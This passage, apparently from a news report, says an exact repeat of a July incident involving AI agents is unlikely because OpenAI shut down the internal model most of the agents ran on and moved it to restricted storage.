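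An exact repeat of the July incident is unlikely because OpenAI has shut down the internal model that most of the agents ran on and moved it to restricted storage. Outside researchers would have to use other models.
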